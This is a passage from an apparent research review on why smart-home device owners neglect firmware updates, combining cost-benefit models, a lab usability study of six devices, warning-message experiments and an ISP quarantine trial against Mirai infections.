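The 300 minutes of trouble in the example might be spent querying a bill and resetting a router. A stranger watching the bedroom camera would be much worse. Suppose the owner would give up 100 hours to avoid being watched, and the update also removes a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of it. That adds 0.001 × 6,000 = 6 minutes to the update's value, bringing the total to 12 minutes, and the ten-minute update is worth installing for the owner's sake alone. If the chance is one in 10,000, it adds only 36 seconds, and skipping the update is still better for the owner.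 Whether neglect is rational can therefore depend on a probability that nobody has measured for home cameras.

A criminal who rents the household's connection could also seriously harm the owner if the police come to the owner's home looking for the criminal. Here too, the evidence shows that criminals use home connections, but not how often an owner is harmed as a result.

Averages may also be the wrong measure for large losses. People insure their houses even though the premium is higher than their average loss, because losing a house would be a disaster. An owner could likewise be right to spend ten minutes preventing an average loss of six minutes if that average comes from a small chance of something terrible. The Shostack + Friends Blog post suggests insurance as an alternative to advice, and guesses that cover against phishing could cost less than a dollar per person a year. Insurance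 can replace stolen money, but it can't restore the privacy someone loses when a stranger watches them through a camera.

### Updates that take seconds

Rational neglect explains why owners skip a ten-minute update much better than why they skip one that takes a single tap in an app. If the update in the example took 30 seconds, installing it would be worthwhile for the owner even at a tenth of the risk, because it would still save 36 seconds on average. An AX21 owner who had to search for the right file had a much stronger reason to skip the update than someone who only has to press a button.

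Updating may take more than a tap, though. In the German survey, the most common reason for not updating was fear that the device would stop working. If a 30-second update has a 5% chance of causing two hours of trouble, it takes an average of 0.5 + 0.05 × 120 = 6.5 minutes, and the owner is again better off skipping it. If the chance is 2%, the average falls to 2.9 minutes and the owner is better off updating. A manufacturer whose updates often break things therefore gives its customers a good reason to avoid them, however quick they are to install.

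Researchers could test this explanation by giving randomly chosen owners a faster way to install the same update. If owners are weighing the effort, many more of those with the faster method should install the update, even without new information about the danger. Present-biased owners would also respond to the shorter time, so the researchers should offer some owners the slow version, booked for next week. An owner who is only postponing the effort might accept the booking, while one who thinks the update isn't worth ten minutes would refuse.

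## Inability: advice that cannot be carried out

Some owners try to update their devices but cannot find or install the update. According to *Am I Just Dumb?* (van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues, 2026), most research on security advice measures whether people comply and treats non-compliance as their fault. But if a setting is missing or nobody can find it, the fault lies with the advice or the device. "Failure to act" is then the wrong description, because these owners did act. On this view, researchers should check whether owners can update before asking why they don't want to.

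Owners are most clearly unable to fix a device when the manufacturer has stopped supplying updates or built in a backdoor itself. People disagree about cases where an update exists but ordinary owners can't work out how to get it.

### One set of advice for every device

Governments give owners much the same advice across countries. Jüttner and Buchmann (2026), in *Cybersecurity Guidance for Smart Homes*, found 21 official pages of general security advice for smart homes in eleven countries. Of these, 18 recommend regular updates for smart devices, and 15 recommend changing default passwords or other login details. Only three mention replacing a smart device once its support period is over, so the owner of an unsupported camera who follows the usual advice will look for an update that doesn't exist.

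General advice often doesn't suit the thousands of products it has to cover. *Easier Said Than Done* (van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues, 2023) examined four pieces of advice that the British, American and Dutch governments all give: change the default password, use a different password for each device, install updates, and switch on automatic updates. The team read the manuals, manufacturers' websites and search results for 40 devices, and found none on which an owner could follow more than two of the four. The paper puts the number of devices that allowed two at 36, but the team's later paper, *All Sorts of Other Reasons to Do It* (van Harten, Hernandez Ganan and colleagues, 2025), puts it at 13. The study covered what manufacturers write about their devices, so it may have missed features that the manuals leave out.

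Owners who search the web for help have to choose between many sources. Turner, Nurse and Li (2021), in *When Googling it doesn't work*, examined 427 web pages from 234 organisations and found that the pages varied widely in credibility and relevance and did not clearly explain how owners could tell which threats applied to their homes.

### Twenty-eight people try to update

In the 2026 study, van Harten and colleagues watched people try to follow the advice on real devices. They bought six products from Amazon's bestseller lists and invited 28 people in the Netherlands to a laboratory. Each person received two printed cards with advice combined from several governments' campaigns. One card covered changing the default password, and the other listed three steps for updating: open the device's app or web page, find "Settings", and select "Update" or look on the supplier's website.

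Each person tried both pieces of advice on three of the six devices, for a total of 168 sessions, half of them about updates. The researchers had already connected the devices to Wi-Fi and to their phone apps. People had about ten minutes per task and could use manuals, help pages and web searches. They showed what they would do but did not install anything or change any password, so that the device stayed in much the same state for the next person.

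The researchers had confirmed beforehand that owners could check and update the firmware on all six devices. Even so, people found out in only 38 of the 84 update sessions whether the firmware was up to date. In 19 sessions they got no further than an update for the phone app, and in 27 they found no update at all.

| Device | Found the firmware's status | Reached only the phone app's update | Found neither | Average time (min:sec) |
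|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP-Link camera | 11 | 1 | 1 | 3:45 |
| Meross smart plug | 9 | 7 | 0 | 3:15 |
| Arlo doorbell chime | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5:22 |
| Amazon Echo Dot speaker | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7:53 |
| SwitchBot humidity meter | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6:23 |
| HP printer | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6:35 |

People succeeded in 11 of 13 sessions with the camera but only 3 of 13 with the printer. If the device made no difference, success rates would vary this much across the six devices only about 2% of the time. At least ten of the 28 participants did well on one device and badly on another, since 21 found the firmware's status at least once and 17 found no update at least once. A lack of motivation can't easily explain that, because these people were presumably about as willing to update a printer as a camera. However, participants also differed a lot from one another, and 13 to 16 sessions per device are too few to estimate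 each device's success rate precisely.

### Menus, labels and the word "firmware"

The updates for the printer and the camera were both four menu levels down, so depth does not explain why the printer was harder to update. The camera's app used the same words as the card and displayed a message that the firmware of all connected devices was up to date, so people knew they had finished. The printer's menus used different words, and people had to leave the phone app and continue in a web browser.

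The Echo Dot had the shortest update process, because its owner only has to ask for an update aloud. But the request had to be phrased in a particular way. "Check for software updates" worked and "Update" did not, and the speaker has no menu where the owner could find the right phrase.

Matching the card's wording was not enough on its own. The humidity meter's app also used the card's terms and was the only one of the six with a Dutch interface, yet half of its sessions ended without an update. The camera's clear status message may have mattered more, but the six devices differ in too many ways to tell which feature made the difference.

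The word "firmware" caused particular trouble. It was the label on the option people needed, but the card never mentioned it. Two participants said they didn't know what it meant. A third thought it sounded like something deep inside the system and left it alone for fear of breaking the device. On the smart plug, the entries for the firmware and the phone app were next to each other in the same menu, and people ended up at the firmware entry in nine sessions and the app entry in seven.

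Instructions helped when people could find the right ones. People consulted help pages, manuals or the web in 26 update sessions. In nine, they found directions to the firmware and then reached it. In five, they found directions to the phone app's update instead, and in 12 they found none. Before the study, the researchers had checked 14 sources for each device, including the manual, the manufacturer's website and the top search results. Ten explained how to update the camera's firmware, but only two explained how to update the printer's.

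### Thinking that the job is done

In all 19 sessions that ended at the phone app, people believed they had followed the advice. These sessions made up 35% of the 54 in which people thought they had updated successfully. NIST's interviewers had already heard owners confuse the app with the firmware when they talked about updates, and in this study the same confusion led people to update the app instead of the firmware.

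Participants who stopped at the app had little reason to suspect a mistake. On a frustration scale from 0 to 100, the median rating was 25 when participants stopped at the app, 10 when they reached the firmware and 90 when they found nothing. One participant realised only in the closing interview that they had updated the printer's app and not the printer. Owners at home have no such interview, and if they think the device is up to date, they have no reason to try again.

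This is a problem for surveys as well, because an owner who says "I install the updates myself" may be sincere and wrong.

The password card led to even more false beliefs. It described a preset password that is easy to find online, the kind that Mirai guessed. Neither the researchers nor the participants found such a password on any of the six devices. But in 51 of the 84 password sessions, people concluded they had followed the advice. In 49 of these, they had found the password for their online account with the manufacturer, which they would have chosen themselves and which Mirai never needed.

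The researchers had told everyone at the start that some settings might not exist, yet nobody concluded that the password was one of them. In the 33 sessions where people found no password setting, they searched for nearly ten minutes on average. Without a message such as "this device has no default password", they couldn't tell a missing setting from one they had overlooked.

Half of the participants blamed themselves at some point, including the one who asked, "Am I just dumb?" But eleven of these 14 found the firmware's status at least once, compared with ten of the 14 who didn't blame themselves. People who blame themselves for a confusing menu may also tell a survey that they don't understand device security, as 23% did in NIST's 2022 survey. That answer may therefore partly reflect how badly manufacturers design their menus.

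### Whose job is it?

Owners might also neglect updates because they think security is somebody else's job. Haney, Acar and Furman (2021) interviewed 40 smart-home owners for *It's the Company, the Government, You and I* and found that the owners saw responsibility as shared between themselves, manufacturers and others such as the government. Owners became concerned about security when they thought this relationship was breaking down.

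In the first 15 interviews for *Perceptions of Smart Home Privacy and Security Responsibility, Concerns, and Mitigations* (Haney, Furman and colleagues, 2019), nine people held themselves at least partly responsible for their devices' security, nine named manufacturers and one named the government. Seven of the nine who accepted responsibility had taken some precaution, compared with one of the other six.

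This could mean that feeling responsible motivates people to act, or that people feel less responsible for things they can't do. *Smart Home Consumers' Privacy and Security Perceptions & Practices* (Haney, Furman and Acar, 2020) reports that owners felt limited responsibility because they had few options or didn't know how to do more. One man among the first 15 was concerned and did consider security his own job, but he did nothing because he had no idea what to do.

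Most owners don't seem to leave the work entirely to others. In the 2022 survey, Haney and colleagues found that between 53% and 74% of people, depending on the device, thought they were mostly or completely responsible for its security, and between 61% and 78% said they were willing to put in the effort. For all five kinds of device, people also thought manufacturers should take on more responsibility than they had. Many of the people who said they were willing may still put the job off, as present bias predicts.

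Some people involved in official campaigns also expect owners to be able to manage their devices. For the 2025 study, van Harten and colleagues spoke to 14 people who worked on the Dutch campaign or had dealings with it, including officials, regulators and manufacturers. One official described checking for an update as "kind of the most user-friendly thing to do". Someone from an internet registry compared devices to cars, which people shouldn't buy if they don't understand them. That standard is reasonable only if a careful buyer can learn to use the product, and the laboratory participants often couldn't work out how to update the printer from the device itself or its instructions.

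After hearing about the 40 devices, everyone accepted that the advice didn't fit many of them, but nobody wanted to abandon the campaign. Its organisers counted website visits and clicks but had no procedure for checking whether people could follow the advice. Van Harten and colleagues blame the incentives, since an organisation may be criticised for giving no advice but faces no penalty for giving advice that doesn't work.

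### Would owners at home do better?

The laboratory study shows what stops people who try, but not how many owners try. Its participants had agreed to attempt every task and received €100 in store credit, whereas at home some of them would never have opened the app. In the German survey, few people said that nobody updated their device. A quarter of that group gave as a reason that they did not understand what to do, but this figure leaves out everyone who wrongly believed they had updated.

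The laboratory was easier than a home in several ways. The devices were already set up, help was available and participants had no household tasks to distract them. The participants were also well educated (22 of the 28 had a higher-education qualification), and 20 had used connected devices before. Those 20 found the firmware's status in half of their sessions and the other eight in a third of theirs, though the difference could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

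Other conditions made the tasks harder. Participants used devices that somebody else had chosen and set up, whereas an owner may have used the same app for months. Five of the six interfaces were in English, and one participant said that reading technical English added a step. So the 45% success rate could be too high or too low for owners in general. The finding that people mistake the app for the firmware is more reliable, because participants made this mistake on all six devices and the finding agrees with NIST's interviews.

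The six devices included no routers or televisions, although the SocksEscort and XCPE botnets consisted largely of these. Updating an AX21 router without a TP-Link account was probably harder than updating any of the six in the laboratory, while a router that updates itself would be easier.

### How difficulty feeds the other explanations

A difficult update raises *c*, the cost to the owner, and also makes it less likely that the effort will achieve anything. If *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, trying pays the owner when

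*c* < *q* × *p* × *L*

Suppose an update is worth $6 to an owner whose time is worth $20 an hour. By the laboratory's figures, an average attempt to update the camera takes $1.25 worth of time and succeeds in 11 of 13 cases, so its expected benefit is $5.08. An average attempt on the printer takes $2.19 worth of time and succeeds in only 3 of 13 cases, so its expected benefit is $1.38. The owner should try to update the camera and leave the printer alone, even though both updates would be equally valuable once installed. The printer's design is the reason for the second decision, though a researcher who saw only the result would call it rational neglect.

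Difficulty also makes present bias more harmful. In the earlier ten-minute example, owners postponed the update if their β was below about 0.95. If searching through menus doubles the job to 20 minutes, owners will postpone it if their β is below about 0.98. Booking a time would also help less, because an owner who sits down on Thursday evening as planned may still not find the right menu.

People may also learn not to try again after a failed attempt, much as they do after an update goes wrong. One participant gave up on a device, saying, "This one's going back to the store."

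The rational neglect explanation can account for owners who give up by treating inability as a high *c*, but it can't account for those who updated the phone app by mistake. They were willing to make the effort, and half of their sessions took about three and a quarter minutes or less. A greater fear of hackers or a larger reward might have made them start sooner, but they would still have stopped at the wrong screen because they thought they had finished.

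## Do warnings change what people do?

Owners who get stuck while trying to update a device need instructions, while those who have never considered that it could be hijacked may need to hear about the risk. Researchers call a message that describes the harm a threat message, and one that explains what to do and says that it works a coping message. They can learn something about what was holding people back by sending the two messages to different groups and comparing what each group does.

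If low salience is the obstacle, a vivid threat message should lead more owners to update, at least for a while. If owners don't know about the update, even a plain notice should help. A threat message should help those who don't know about the harm. If owners can't find the update, they need a coping message with directions that work on their device. If they are rationally neglecting the update, neither kind of message should have much effect unless it changes their beliefs about *c*, *p* or *L*.

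Present-biased owners are likely to promise more updates than they install. A threat message could still get the earlier owner, whose β is 0.7, to install an update that takes $5 worth of time, but it would have to convince them that the update was worth more than $7.14, because 0.7 × $7.14 is $5.

When a message gets people to update, its success can fit several explanations of why they hadn't done so before. Even a rational owner should become more willing to update after reading that attacks are more common than they thought. Comparing messages that give the same facts in different words is more informative, because someone who only weighs the pros and cons of updating should respond to each in the same way.

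### Protection motivation theory

Much of the research on security messages uses protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983. In this theory, people judge a threat by how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them. Rogers called this likelihood "vulnerability", which here doesn't mean a software flaw. People also judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy), whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy), and how much money, time and effort it would take (response cost). They are more willing to protect themselves when they rate the first four factors higher, and less willing when they rate the response cost higher. The revised theory also includes the rewards of not acting, such as an uninterrupted evening.

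These beliefs correspond closely to the quantities in the earlier formulas. Severity is *L*, response cost is *c*, and self-efficacy is *q*, the chance that an attempt to update succeeds. We can split *p* into the chance of a hijacking without the update, *v*, and the share of that chance that the update removes, *e*. Trying to update then pays the owner when

*c* < *q* × *v* × *e* × *L*

The invented router has a 3% risk before the update and a 1% risk after, so *v* is 0.03 and *e* is two thirds, which gives the same *p* as before, 0.02. Rogers's theory concerns what people believe about these quantities, and those beliefs may be far from the truth.

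The formula shows why the two kinds of message can have different results. By the earlier figures, an attempt to update the laboratory's printer took $2.19 worth of time and had an expected benefit of $1.38. A threat message that doubled the harm the owner expected would raise the benefit to $2.77 and make the attempt seem worthwhile, but 10 of 13 attempts would still fail. Directions that made the printer as easy to update as the camera would let 11 of 13 attempts succeed.

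Threat messages might backfire. According to Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992), people who feel threatened but doubt they can do anything about it may try to control their fear instead of the danger. The owner of a vulnerable printer, for example, might decide that nobody would bother to hack a printer.

### What hundreds of studies found

People are more likely to take a precaution if they believe that it works and that they can manage it. Mou, Cohen and colleagues (2022) combined 92 studies in *A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature* and found that these two beliefs had the largest average effects on security behaviour. Three of Rogers's five beliefs predicted intentions as expected, but the evidence was mixed for beliefs about how likely the threat was, and beliefs about how burdensome the precaution was had no clear effect.

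*Examining the differential effectiveness of fear appeals in information security management* (2023) combined 341 articles and found that beliefs about efficacy were better predictors of people's motivation to protect themselves than beliefs about the threat. Fear mattered more than the belief that a threat existed, which agrees with Weber's argument that people can know about a risk without feeling alarmed.

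The 2023 analysis found that cost "as currently measured" had no effect. This is some evidence against rational neglect, since an owner who weighs costs and benefits should care about cost, but the result may not hold for other measures of cost. The analysis also found that the rewards of not acting strongly reduced motivation, and the main reward for skipping an update is the time and effort saved.

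These analyses rely heavily on correlations, which can be misleading. Someone who already updates their devices will probably say that updating works and that they know how to do it, even if neither belief led them to start.

People don't always do what they intend to do. Mou and colleagues found that intentions and behaviour were most closely related at work and where people had to comply with rules. People who intend to update a device at home, where nobody checks, may be less likely to do it.

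Research on security training suggests how large the gap between beliefs and behaviour can be. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies and found that training improved attitudes, knowledge and other predictors of behaviour by 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect. The estimate for behaviour itself was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. Because that interval includes both no benefit and a large one, the paper's conclusion that current training clearly fails to change behaviour is too strong.

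### A test with leaked passwords

In their password study, Zou and colleagues tested the two kinds of message separately and together. They told 1,386 Americans about a real data breach involving their email address and recommended changing the password for the breached website. One group received only this recommendation. The other groups also received a threat message, a coping message or both.

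The threat message explained that criminals use programs to try stolen passwords on hundreds of accounts within seconds, so people are at risk even if they aren't promising targets. The coping message listed the steps for changing the password, linked to the website and said the job would take only a few minutes. Two weeks later, 1,175 participants reported whether they had changed the password.

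| Message | Intended to change the password | Reported having changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 58.2% | 22.7% |
| Threat message | 67.3% | 28.0% |
| Coping message | 62.9% | 27.3% |
| Both messages | 62.3% | 31.1% |

Zou and colleagues report that people who received both messages were 1.54 times more likely to act than those who received only the recommendation, but this figure is an odds ratio. The percentage who acted was 1.37 times as high, and about 12 people had to read both messages for one more to report changing their password.

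Even these modest effects are uncertain. When Zou and colleagues compared all four groups at once, chance could explain the differences in both intentions (*p* = 0.11) and actions (*p* = 0.15). Of their six planned comparisons with the recommendation-only group, two passed the usual significance threshold (both *p* = 0.02). The threat message raised intentions, and the two messages together raised actions. Even if no message had any effect, the chance of at least one of six comparisons passing could be as high as one in four.

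We can get larger groups by combining everyone who read a particular message, whether or not they also read the other. Of those who read the threat message, 29.5% reported changing their password, compared with 25.0% of those who didn't read it. For the coping message, the figures were 29.1% and 25.4%. So each message may have added about four percentage points, and there is little sign that one worked better than the other.

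The coping message also failed to make people more confident that they could change the password, or to convince them that it would take less effort. The threat message made people feel more at risk, as intended, but it also strengthened their belief that a new password would help. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what people would do if a message did make them feel more capable.

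Many participants had little reason to act. Among those who knew they had an account, 87% used it once a year or less, and the account was rated unimportant in about three quarters of the answers. Neglecting such an account may be rational. Others wanted to change the password but couldn't find the account or never received the password reset email.

The recommendation may have mattered more than the messages that accompanied it. About 82% of participants hadn't known that the breach affected them, and nearly a quarter of those who received only the recommendation later reported changing their password. Few of them would have had another reason to change the password of an account they rarely used. This fits the unawareness explanation, but every group in the experiment received a notice, so we can't tell how many of the changes the notice caused.

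### Easy updates and dangerous delays

In another online experiment, 120 American adults each read four hypothetical messages about software updates. For each message, they chose whether to install the update immediately, schedule it or dismiss the message. Sixty-five of the participants were aged 18 to 25, and 55 were 65 or older.

For 56 participants, the messages differed in how easy they made the update sound. Some said that people would have to save their work and might need to reinstall applications, while others said the update would be brief and save all work automatically. The other 64 read either that the update would ensure ongoing security or that not installing it would put the system at serious risk.

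Making the update easier led people to choose more secure responses (*p* = 0.033), but the effect of the stronger warning could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.097). The researchers concluded that coping information was more effective, but these results do not show this, because the two effects could be about the same size and still fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold.

The result may also have more to do with inconvenience than with ability. An update that might force someone to reinstall applications is more trouble than a quick one. A person who weighs the effort against the benefits would prefer the quick update, even if they could install either.

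Older adults seemed to respond better to the messages about ease than to those about danger. Of the 29 who read about danger, 14 dismissed every message, compared with 5 of the 26 who read about ease. Among younger adults, the difference was small. These groups are too small for precise estimates, and nobody had to install anything.

### Three trials in Australia

BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, tested security advice in randomised trials in 2019 and 2020. BETA's *Technical appendix* (2021) describes a trial with 1,186 people from small and medium-sized businesses. One group received no advice. The others read advice about updates, backups and fake emails as plain text, as an infographic, or as a quiz followed by the infographic.

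Of people who read any version of the advice, 87% strongly intended to check for software updates in the next seven days or already had a system for doing so, compared with 79% of those who read none. Plain text worked as well as the infographic. But people answered soon after reading that updates were important, so some may have given the answer they thought the government wanted.

Three weeks later, between 93% and 95% of those who had received advice reported installing updates automatically or frequently, compared with 91% of the others. Only 229 people answered this question, too few to tell such a small difference from chance. There was also little room to improve, because most of the comparison group already reported good habits.

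A second trial, with 4,489 people, tested whether advice worked better when it came from a particular person. According to BETA's *password123* (2021), some participants read advice from an expert or an ordinary user, and others read it without a named speaker. In one example, a graphic designer called Christina described losing $9,700 because she reused a weak password.

Adding a speaker had no effect on people's intentions to use strong and different passwords, even though a story like Christina's should make the harm easier to picture. It may have slightly increased their intentions to update software, though BETA had only moderate confidence in this result. Whether the advice emphasised financial losses or other consequences also made little difference. BETA suggests that the text may have been too long, or the speakers unconvincing. Still, these results are evidence against the idea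 that a vivid story is enough to make people protect themselves.

The third trial measured what people did with a real email. In February 2020, 54,312 subscribers to a government alert service received a message about online threats. Some versions included an icon that said "Act Quickly". BETA split the results into two halves and used the second to check what it had found in the first. In the second half, 3.56% of people sent this icon clicked a link in the email, compared with 2.94% of those sent no icon. That is about one extra click for every 160 emails.

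Even that small increase may not have led to more protection. The icon raised the share of people who clicked to print or save the email from 0.94% to 1.59%, an increase about as large as its whole effect on clicks. These people may have followed the advice later or filed it and forgotten about it. They had signed up for security alerts, so ordinary owners would probably pay less attention.

### Winning money or not losing it

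Rodríguez-Priego, van Bavel and colleagues (2020), in *Framing Effects on Online Security Behavior*, tested two descriptions of the same incentive. They gave 120 people in Spain money to spend in a laboratory version of an online shop. Everyone read a warning to "navigate safely". Half also read in the warning that they could win the maximum payment if they did, and the other half read that they could lose part of their payment if they didn't.

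Participants then made five decisions that affected their risk of a simulated cyberattack, such as which password to use, which seller to buy from and whether to log out. Their total risk could range from 5% to 65%, and an attack would reduce their payment. People who read about winning had an average risk of 33.2%, compared with 28.4% for those who read about losing (*p* = 0.019).

The real incentive was the same in both groups, so the wording should not have mattered to someone who only weighed costs and benefits. The difference between the groups is therefore some evidence that how a message feels can affect behaviour. But no group read a neutral warning, so we can't tell whether talk of losses made people more careful or talk of winning made them less careful. Also, none of the five decisions showed a clear difference on its own.

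Participants also stood to lose their own money and would find out within the session whether they had. The loss that a router's owner could honestly be warned about is often smaller or less certain.

### Alerts about devices at home

Jüttner, Löffler and Buchmann (2025), in *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes*, used a language model to turn technical alerts about possible attacks involving connected devices into 60 notifications for ordinary people. Each notification named a device, such as a smart speaker, and gave two or four steps for dealing with the problem. The instructions were for beginners, people with some experience, or experts.

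The 130 participants each read 30 notifications and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to act on them. The intermediate messages averaged 4.34, compared with 3.81 for the expert messages and 3.62 for the beginner ones. People with little technical skill also preferred the intermediate messages. Those messages typically gave specific steps, such as installing new firmware or changing the Wi-Fi password, whereas some beginner messages gave only vague ones, such as consulting an expert.

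All the notifications warned of a possible problem, so the difference probably came mainly from the instructions. This supports the idea that people want to know exactly what to do. But a score of 4.34 is just above the middle of the scale. Jüttner and colleagues also measured what people thought they would do, not what they did. Their participants rated themselves as fairly skilled with technology, and most lived in Britain.

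People can also like instructions that don't work. One intermediate message told owners of an Amazon Echo Dot to check for new firmware in the phone app, but in van Harten and colleagues' study, participants had to ask the speaker aloud. A rating doesn't show whether an owner who followed the message would have got new firmware.

### When people stop noticing

People tend to respond less to a signal each time they encounter it, which psychologists call habituation. A warning may get someone's attention the first time, but by the tenth they may close it without reading it.

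Jüttner and colleagues warn that frequent alerts and false alarms can also make people stop trusting security messages. This differs from habituation because an owner can read an alert carefully and still sensibly ignore it. Suppose dealing with an alert takes $5 worth of time and prevents $60 of harm if the alert is real. If only one alert in 20 is real, responding prevents $3 of harm on average, so the owner is better off ignoring every alert. At one in ten, the average rises to $6, and responding to them all is worthwhile.

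Researchers could test why people ignore a repeated warning by changing how it looks. A new design should bring back some attention if people had stopped noticing the warning, but if they had learned that most alerts were false, it should make little difference once they recognised where the warning came from.

The Spanish shopping experiment is weak evidence that a warning's influence can fade quickly. All 120 participants chose a secure connection immediately after closing the warning, even though it meant waiting a minute. Only 33 logged out at the end, although a copy of the warning had stayed at the top of the screen. Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues suggest that participants may have been more concerned about safety early on because they had just read the message. But choosing a connection and logging out are such different decisions that the experiment can't show whether habituation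 was the reason.

Experiments that deliver a message only once can't measure whether people pay less attention to repeated messages. Zou and colleagues note that the earlier experiments they reviewed could not show whether messages produced lasting habits or a single action, and their own study ended after two weeks. A home with 24 devices could receive dozens of notices a year. If attention fades, the tenth message about a router will achieve less than these experiments suggest, even if the first one works.

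### Which explanation fits best?

Some of the most promising evidence suggests that people fail to act because they don't know about the risk. Many people changed a password after learning of a breach they hadn't known about. There is weaker evidence that people fail to act because the risk doesn't stand out enough. People took fewer risks when a warning mentioned losses rather than gains, but vivid stories and urgent icons had little effect. They should have worked better if a lack of vividness were the main obstacle.

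The evidence on inability is harder to interpret. People who feel able to protect themselves are more likely to do so, but the coping message in the password experiment did not make participants feel more able. None of the experiments described here gave owners tested directions for a particular device and then checked its firmware.

The small effects are consistent with rational neglect, and so is the finding that people were more willing to install an update that sounded easier. But a badly written message would also have a small effect, so these results do not show that people were weighing effort against benefit. In the password experiment, about 63% intended to act but only 27% reported doing so. This gap is not clear evidence of present bias, because some of those who did not report acting had tried and failed.

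A field experiment with router owners could separate these explanations better. Internet providers already write to some customers with infected devices, but a manufacturer could contact owners before an infection. It could choose one router model with an update that owners must install themselves, then randomly divide its owners into five groups. One group would get no message for the first two weeks, and another would get only a plain notice that the update existed. The other three would get the notice plus a threat message, tested directions for that model, or both.

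The manufacturer should record both who opened the update page and whose firmware changed. If owners hadn't known they needed to update, the plain notice should produce most of the updates. If they knew but weren't paying attention to the risk, the threat message should lead more people to open the page and install the update. If they weren't able to install it, the threat message might lead more people to open the page but few more to finish, while the directions would help those who had already started.

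Such an experiment would need roughly 1,900 owners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 29% in the share of owners who update, which is about the size of the separate effects in the password experiment. A manufacturer with hundreds of thousands of routers in use could run an experiment of this size, and could repeat the messages for later updates to see whether owners stopped responding.

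## What owners do when the risk interrupts them

An internet provider can warn a customer about a security problem by quarantining their connection, which is much harder to ignore than an email. The quarantine, also called a walled garden, blocks most of the connection until the customer deals with the problem. Customers who try to open a website see a page about the problem instead.

Quarantine adds an immediate cost to neglect. If *K* is what the lost connection costs the owner, fixing the problem pays when

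*c* < *p* × *L* + *K*

In an earlier example, a ten-minute update saved its owner only six minutes on average, so it made sense to skip it. In quarantine, it makes sense to install it if *K*, the trouble of being offline, is worth more than four minutes to the owner. An owner with a β of 0.7 counts the six minutes of later protection as 4.2, so *K* has to exceed 5.8 minutes. Being offline would easily cause that much trouble for a household that wants to watch a film or work from home. Quarantine also alerts owners who didn't know about the problem, and those who couldn't picture the harm now feel a consequence.

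Four of the five explanations therefore predict that quarantine will work, while the fifth, inability, predicts that it will fail. If quarantine failed, that would be good evidence of inability, but if it worked, we still wouldn't know which of the other four had held the owners back.

### A trial with 123 customers

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested quarantine on customers of a European provider whose devices were infected with Mirai. In a trial from November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly divided 123 customers into three groups. The provider quarantined 40, emailed 40 and told the other 43 nothing for 14 days.

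Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved sites, which included online banks, webmail and a forum for elderly people. They could leave quarantine immediately by filling in a form about what they had done, but they lost this option after two quarantines within 30 days. They could also ask the provider's staff to release them, or wait 30 days.

The researchers used daily infection reports, decoy devices and a large block of unused internet addresses to find out which customers were still infected. Mirai scans the internet for devices to infect, so an infected device eventually contacts addresses that nobody has a normal reason to contact. A customer counted as clean after 14 days only if no sign of infection appeared in the following 21 days either.

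| Group | Clean after 5 days | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 88% | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email | 55% | 77% | 74 hours |
| Told nothing | 60% | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantined customers got rid of Mirai faster than customers who heard nothing, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.036). The size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups were small. After 14 days the gap was 18 percentage points, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 3 to 34.

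Email made no detectable difference, though a trial of this size could easily miss an improvement of 15 or 20 points. Many customers may also not have seen the email. When the researchers later phoned 16 people from this group, only eight remembered receiving it and six remembered reading it. All 18 people they reached from the quarantine group had read their notice.

Better instructions made no clear difference either. Before the trial, the provider had quarantined 97 other customers and sent them an older message that used terms such as "Telnet" and buried the steps in the text. Of them, 88% were clean after 14 days, with a median infection time of 27 hours. The new message listed numbered steps in plainer language. Results improved slightly, but this could be due to chance or to the two groups receiving their messages at different times.

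### Clean without being told

Almost three quarters of the customers who heard nothing were also clean after two weeks. Remediation is any removal of an infection or vulnerability, deliberate or not, and Mirai often disappears without anyone deciding to remove it because it runs in a device's working memory, which a restart clears. Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices in a laboratory, and restarting them stopped the malware on every one. At home, a power cut or unplugging a camera to move it would do the same.

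In the group that received no notices, about 37% of infections were seen only once or twice and were gone within an hour. The provider's business customers, who also received no notices, became clean more slowly, with 58% clean after 14 days. Businesses probably leave more of their devices on all the time, which fits the idea that ordinary restarts remove many infections.

So the 92% figure is a poor measure of how many owners acted because of the quarantine. If 74% would have become clean anyway, about four fifths of the clean-ups in the quarantine group would have happened within two weeks without it. The best measures of the effect on owners are the difference between the groups and how much sooner the quarantined customers became clean.

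A restart also leaves the vulnerability in place. When the researchers reconnected the seven laboratory devices to the internet, attackers reinfected six of them within an hour on average, and the router in under two minutes. The seventh, a camera, lasted 48 hours because it refused all logins for half an hour after a wrong password.

Few homes caught Mirai again, even though they should have been reinfected almost immediately. Of the 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only five showed signs of infection in the next five months. Some had unplugged the device or changed its password. But customers whom the provider had not notified also stayed clean for at least three weeks, and Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for this. They could not fully rule out that other malware, which their sensors did not recognise, had taken over some of the devices.

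The results may not apply to newer malware. JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) covers the traffic that hijacked devices in Japan send to find open Telnet services. The share of this traffic with Mirai's characteristics had fallen to around 30% by March 2026. Where newer malware survives a restart, fewer devices will be cleaned by accident.

Owners sometimes remove malware that survives a restart. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes an earlier survey of people whose home storage devices were infected with QSnatch, which is malware of this kind. They removed it when they received a notice or soon afterwards, which suggests that the notice prompted them.

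### Unplugging, resetting and scanning the wrong machine

Çetin and colleagues interviewed 76 customers by phone, of whom 60 remembered reading a notice. Of those, 23 said they had reset a device, 22 had changed a password and 22 had disconnected a device. Only one mentioned installing new firmware, though the notices hadn't asked for that.

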